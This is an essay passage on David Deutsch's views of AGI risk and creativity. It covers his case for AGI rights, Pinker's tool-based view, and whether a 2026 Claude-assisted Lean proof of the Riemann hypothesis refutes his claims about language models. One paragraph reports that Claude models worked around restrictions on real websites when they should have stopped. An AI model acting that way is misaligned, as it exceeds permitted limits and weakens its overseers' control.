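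Deutsch takes some comfort from the same history. Those societies stagnated rather than turning the world into paperclips, because minds forced to think in only one way are bad at solving unexpected problems. But the dictatorships of the twentieth century killed tens of millions of people even though they were less inventive than their free rivals. Deutsch also says that we have had the Enlightenment since then and "know better now", but that would help only if an AGI learned from us.

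### Rights as a safety policy

Deutsch thinks that people in open societies, AGIs included, have no inherent tendency to violence. He also thinks that slaves are entitled to rebel, and that sooner or later some do. He concludes that giving AGIs full human rights and membership of our culture will prevent the "robot apocalypse", while trying to keep them obedient could cause it. He told Pinker that a slave revolt was the most plausible way for AGI to end in doom.

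Some of Deutsch's admirers put this more harshly. One called the design of "friendly" AI an attempt at "built-in mind control", as quoted by a commenter on a 2022 blog post by Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk.

Deutsch expects that we would have to change some laws, including those on education, before creating an AGI. He is encouraged by how well societies already absorb new people, and guesses that at most one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger. But that figure describes human children. Ali Afroz, a Deep Dish reader, observed that people normally have little to fear from him because of his genes and circumstances, and that he would worry about any random human who acquired superhuman powers. Patel also told Deutsch that Cowen had replied to this optimism by saying that destroying things is far easier than building them. If so, one hostile AGI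 might matter more than millions of friendly ones.

Treating AGIs well could still be right, and cruelty would give them a reason to fight us, but good treatment would not guarantee our safety.

Pinker would avoid the problem by building tools instead of agents. He considers AGI an incoherent idea because he sees intelligence as a collection of mechanisms, each suited to particular problems. He sees no more need for one machine that does everything than for one that both flies the Atlantic and performs brain surgery. He regards safety as part of ordinary engineering, like fitting brakes to a car. Deutsch and Pinker both reject doom, but their reasons conflict. Pinker thinks a machine need not have goals of its own, whereas Deutsch thinks any truly creative machine would have them and could improve them.

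### Agents that are neither tools nor persons

Deutsch agrees with Pinker about engineering for everything short of AGI. He compared research on AGI safety to research on starship safety, which nobody can do before knowing how starships will work. He considered AI safety a real but "much more boring" subject, like deciding how many deaths to accept from driverless cars.

This division leaves out systems that act on their own without being persons. In "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. The company judged the impact minimal. These actions are a problem even if Claude is not a person, and giving it rights would not solve it. Deutsch could fairly call them faults in a tool, but a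 tool that finds its own way around a restriction is harder to test than a car, because its makers cannot list in advance everything it might try.

In 2022, Patel had asked Deutsch about a related possibility, a program that learned from financial history how to make a trillion dollars. Deutsch replied that the value would come from its designer's idea, and that most economic value depends on creativity that only people have. His answer is about who deserves the credit, but the program's owner would be powerful either way. Someone who used a less capable program to help make a virus would be powerful too, and Pinker took that danger seriously.

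### Two converts

Two writers who once expected doom have described how Deutsch changed their minds. One had regarded AI as humanity's greatest threat for about a decade, after reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* when it came out. Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity persuaded the writer that this view was entirely mistaken. Hall's series on "AI 2027" came later and clearly stated what the writer already believed. The writer published a summary of the case that borrowed many of Hall's examples, but rejected his claim that the "AI 2027" team, who favoured slowing AI down and stronger global governance, had cynical motives. When a reader objected, the writer agreed that the summary had been unfair and added corrections, recalling having once sincerely held the same fears.

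Deep Dish had also read Bostrom, in about 2016, and announced a change of mind in 2025. Hundreds of people responded. In a follow-up post, Deep Dish still maintained that an AGI would be a universal explainer like us and that language models would not become one, but conceded that thinking much faster could make an AGI a far greater threat than any human child, and ended up "slightly closer to the doomer camp" than before. The original post had drawn on a 2023 essay in which Sarah Constantin argued that AI lacked whatever makes human intelligence special. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin writes that she no longer believes this and expects the industry to create real minds sooner or later.

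Deep Dish now favours caution about creating AGI, arguing that nobody should risk ruin. Deutsch dislikes the precautionary principle, and when Patel asked him about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, he was suspicious of any demand that all laboratories stop. But he accepted that it could be reasonable, in principle, to delay the experiments until people had learned how to make the laboratories secure, because deciding what to find out first is part of research.

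## Whether language models can create: the tests Deutsch named and the results of 2025 and 2026

Deutsch's confidence that AGI is far away depends on his claim that present methods cannot produce it. In January 2024 he said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, would show he was wrong about language models. Less than three years later, a mathematician working with a language model proved the hypothesis.

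### "It never was intelligent"

When Deutsch recorded *The Deutsch Files I* with Naval and Hall, he had been using ChatGPT since March 2023. He called it a phenomenal chatbot and said he had expected to wait decades for one that good. But when Hall asked whether it was getting more intelligent, he answered, "It never was intelligent." He thought it understood neither its users nor its own replies. He also thought people imagined it had crossed some threshold because the quality had jumped so suddenly, and he compared the jump to switching to an electric car.

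He had tried to get a picture of Socrates sitting among his friends, including the young Plato, who was a wrestler. The program put Socrates on a sort of throne. When Deutsch asked for him to sit at everyone else's level, the program lowered him but still made him the tallest, and it now showed Plato without a shirt. Deutsch asked several more times for Plato to be clothed, without success. He said that even the worst human artist understands an instruction to change this to that, but he added that he might be underestimating the program because he was not yet good at writing prompts.

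Naval then put to Deutsch an argument he had heard from AI researchers, that a model starts by memorising sums but works out a general method of addition given enough computing power, and that other abilities should emerge in the same way. Deutsch compared the model to a student who does endless practice papers and gets a feel for maths tests without learning any maths. He said that ChatGPT never knows what multiplication is. He added, "So, if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong." He did not expect them to prove it "or anything like it", but thought they might do amazing things while trying.

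A complaint about Plato's shirt applies only until the next version of the program. The remark about Riemann was a much better test because anyone could check it later.

### Why he won't define creativity

Deutsch has to rely on examples like this because he thinks nobody can define creativity. If somebody did, a programmer could build a formal system, with fixed starting points and rules, that met the definition. Its output would stay within those rules, but creative people sometimes go outside the rules they began with.

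Deutsch's example is the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that the usual axioms of arithmetic, if consistent, leave some true statements about numbers unprovable. Deutsch told Naval that a system that knew only those axioms could never produce Gödel's theorem, because Gödel had to go outside the system and explain it.

The example doesn't quite work, because Gödel's method turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers, and logicians have since shown that the ordinary axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove his theorem in that coded form. Deutsch could answer that somebody first had to see that numbers could stand for proofs. A bigger problem is that he expects an AGI to be a program, and every program follows fixed rules. If following fixed rules made creativity impossible, nobody could write an AGI, and on his account of the brain there would be no creative people either.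 The argument may be a good reason not to define creativity, but it can't show that language models lack it.

Deutsch agreed that ChatGPT could mix old ideas, but he also denies that creativity is only that. He said that *On the Origin of Species* is somewhere among all possible hundred-page books, but that Darwin did not find it by searching through them, and nobody could. Darwin gave the familiar words "natural" and "selection" a new meaning that solved a very old problem. Deutsch guessed that if he gave ChatGPT the first sentence of a page of Darwin, it would continue in good English but add nothing to that sentence. He also said that a creative thinker uses a failed guess to make a better one, and that existing systems could not.

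### The Berlin exchange

Deutsch accepted another test on 24 September 2025. Sam Altman was at the publisher Axel Springer's Berlin headquarters to collect an award, and the company's head, Mathias Döpfner, asked him on stage about his favourite book. It was Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and Döpfner surprised Altman by bringing Deutsch in live from Oxford, according to a Business Insider report summarised in telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*.

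Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had figured out quantum gravity, the theory physicists still lack that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes Altman as saying the model could also "tell you its story of how it did it", including why it had decided to work on that problem. He asked whether that would make it an AGI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* quotes Deutsch's reply as "I think it would, yes."

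Deutsch considered the story essential. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your* quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". Windows Central objected that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at a wide range of other things. The objection is fair if AGI means matching people across most tasks. But Deutsch regards the ability to create explanations as all or nothing, so for him one clear case would be enough.

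One difficulty with the test is that language models are good at telling plausible stories. Anyone who applied it would have to compare the model's story with a record of what the model did and what its users asked for.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at certain well-understood points and on one particular line. If he was right, the number of primes up to any size is always close to the number mathematicians expect.

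In the summer of 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros in question lie on the line, up from the 41.6% that mathematicians had previously proved. At that point Deutsch's forecast looked exactly right, including his prediction of amazing things in the course of trying.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes him as a serious number theorist with a Harvard fellowship and a job at Anthropic. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers had confirmed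 that the code compiled and that the theorem it proved really was the Riemann hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and reports, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the result depends on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

In his announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. He planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

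He gives one example. Mathematicians proved a simpler relative of the hypothesis long ago. One way to prove it, Stepanov's method, uses multiplicity, which is roughly the number of times an expression vanishes at the same point. Mathematicians can find multiplicity with calculus, but there is no obvious way to do calculus on whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude tried to get the same effect from a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested making the chain's length the square root of the size of the numbers under study, which would mean about a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

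Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and his account is generous, but it still gives him a substantial part, as does the report by Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Kakaes described months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance.

Few people had expected this so soon. Mowshowitz notes that forecasters on the site Metaculus were still predicting 2035 a week earlier. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October the mathematician Terence Tao had said the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI. So Deutsch's guess was ordinary, except that he had offered it as a test of his view of what these programs are.

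### What did Deutsch get wrong?

Deutsch used "they" to mean programs like ChatGPT, and Claude is one. Claude had expert help, but Deutsch had not asked for a proof without any. He had also ruled out "anything like it", and by November several results were candidates for that description. In September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. De Toffoli and Duede explain in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the problem carries the same million-dollar prize as the Riemann hypothesis. Earlier, in March, the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. Willison (2026) quotes him celebrating an advance in "creative problem solving".

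Deutsch's forecast failed, and by his own words he was wrong, though it is less clear about what. The natural reading is that he was wrong about the claim he had just been arguing for, that a program like ChatGPT doesn't learn maths and never will by getting more computing power. He did not say that a proof would make the program a person, so he can still deny that Claude is one.

The test he accepted in Berlin remains open. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists "a candidate framework for quantizing gravity" among the results AI helped produce in November. But the framework is not yet a solution, since no computer can certify a theory of physics the way Lean certifies a proof. According to the same article, human researchers still set the agenda, so the condition about choosing the problem isn't met either.

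As of early December 2026, Deutsch does not appear to have commented publicly on the Riemann proof. The three replies that follow are reconstructed from his earlier arguments and from what other people said about the proof.

Popper wanted scientists to agree beforehand on what would refute a theory, because afterwards they can always save it by reinterpreting its terms or adding an excuse. A theory saved this way tells us less about the world. He allowed new assumptions if people could test them separately. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. They then pointed a telescope to where that planet should be and found Neptune.

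### Does it matter who chose the problem?

Deutsch's most natural reply is that Alpöge chose the problem and steered the work. This reply would be consistent with his earlier position. He had argued since at least 2019 that people, unlike programs, create their own objectives, and the test he accepted fourteen months before the proof included that condition.

Other people make a similar point. Within a week of the proof, a fellow researcher told Olle Häggström that AI cannot be creative because no AI has ever come up with a question on par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. Still, the observation that no AI has come up with such a question is reasonable. Noam Brown of OpenAI had said that the company's own model "isn't building new branches of mathematics" (quoted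 in The Algorithmic Bridge).

Still, the January 2024 test was to prove a theorem, no matter who had chosen it. Supervisors often give doctoral students a problem, and nobody thinks that a student who solves it has shown no creativity. Deutsch would probably say that the student could have refused, or become more interested in something else. That may be a real difference between the student and Claude, but it concerns what each wants to do and doesn't show that Claude understood no mathematics.

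The expert help Claude received is a weaker reason to discount the result, because other AI results needed much less. OpenAI released 377 such results in October, most from a single prompt, according to Kakaes's report in Torres. VentureBeat reports that a 16-year-old school student running AI models from her laptop settled some of the conjectures that were resolved in November.

### A proof that nobody can read

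Alpöge did not publish a paper with his proof. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that he had been joking and that it was about 60,000. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

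A follower of Deutsch might therefore say that Claude has produced a certificate and explained nothing. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue similarly, without relying on Deutsch. They write that for most of history, people who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and could pass those ideas on. A reader could in principle check the proof without trusting anybody. They think mathematicians should keep asking for proofs that people can understand and share. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as knowledge.

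This fits Deutsch's old thought experiment about an oracle that predicts everything but explains nothing. But he would have trouble denying that the Riemann proof is a proof. In *The Fabric of Reality* he expected that quantum computers would one day prove theorems by methods no human could check step by step, and he was willing to count those as proofs. He could say that the Riemann proof isn't an explanation, and for now he would have a good case, but his 2024 test required only a proof.

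The proof may also become readable. Within two days, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to it in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The draft is far from finished, because its main inequality still depends on thirteen statements that it does not prove. By 25 November, Rubinstein was also checking a shortened version of the Lean code. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the proof's ideas.

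We also can't tell whether Claude understood the proof from the fact that people don't yet understand it. Fortune (2026) reports that, for one mathematician, understanding something means making it fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. A better test of Claude's understanding than the length of the code would be to give Claude only the central idea and ask it to rebuild the argument, or to adapt the argument to a problem it has not seen.

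### Can the wider theory survive?

The forecast followed from Deutsch's view of language models only if one also assumed that proving the Riemann hypothesis takes real understanding. He could give up that assumption and keep the rest of his view. People once thought that playing chess at the highest level took understanding too, and when a machine did it, most of them decided that chess didn't require understanding after all.

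The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes that mathematicians have so far found nothing fundamentally new in the proof's methods, and he likens Claude's approach to the brute force that Deep Blue used against Kasparov. He bases this partly on an automatic analysis of how widely the proof draws on different fields, and warns that he is not a mathematician.

But "brute force" is hard to reconcile with Deutsch's point about Darwin. If the whole universe could not find one page of the *Origin* by going through the possibilities, no computer could have found a proof thousands of pages long that way. The search had to be narrowed enormously. Alpöge did part of this, but by his account Claude did a lot of the rest, including coming up with ideas he found astonishing.

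The idea did not come from Lean, a proof checker, which can reject a bad step but can't show which ideas are worth pursuing. Lean did help with a weakness that had made experts doubtful. In July, Buzzard told Fortune that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. When a model writes in Lean, the checker rejects filler and shows where the argument failed, so the model can try something else. Popper's followers ought to recognise this as guessing and criticism, at least within mathematics. It is also hard to reconcile with Deutsch's 2024 claim that such systems cannot use a failed guess to make a better one.

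Under Popper's rule, Deutsch could drop the assumption about Riemann if he said what would now count against his view. The Berlin test partly does this. But in 2024 the inability of language models to do deep mathematics was supposed to show that they don't understand it. If they can do deep mathematics without understanding it, their earlier failures weren't evidence that they lacked understanding, and Deutsch needs another way to tell whether they have it. The Berlin test may not provide one in the most likely case, in which a model solves quantum gravity because a physicist asked it to.
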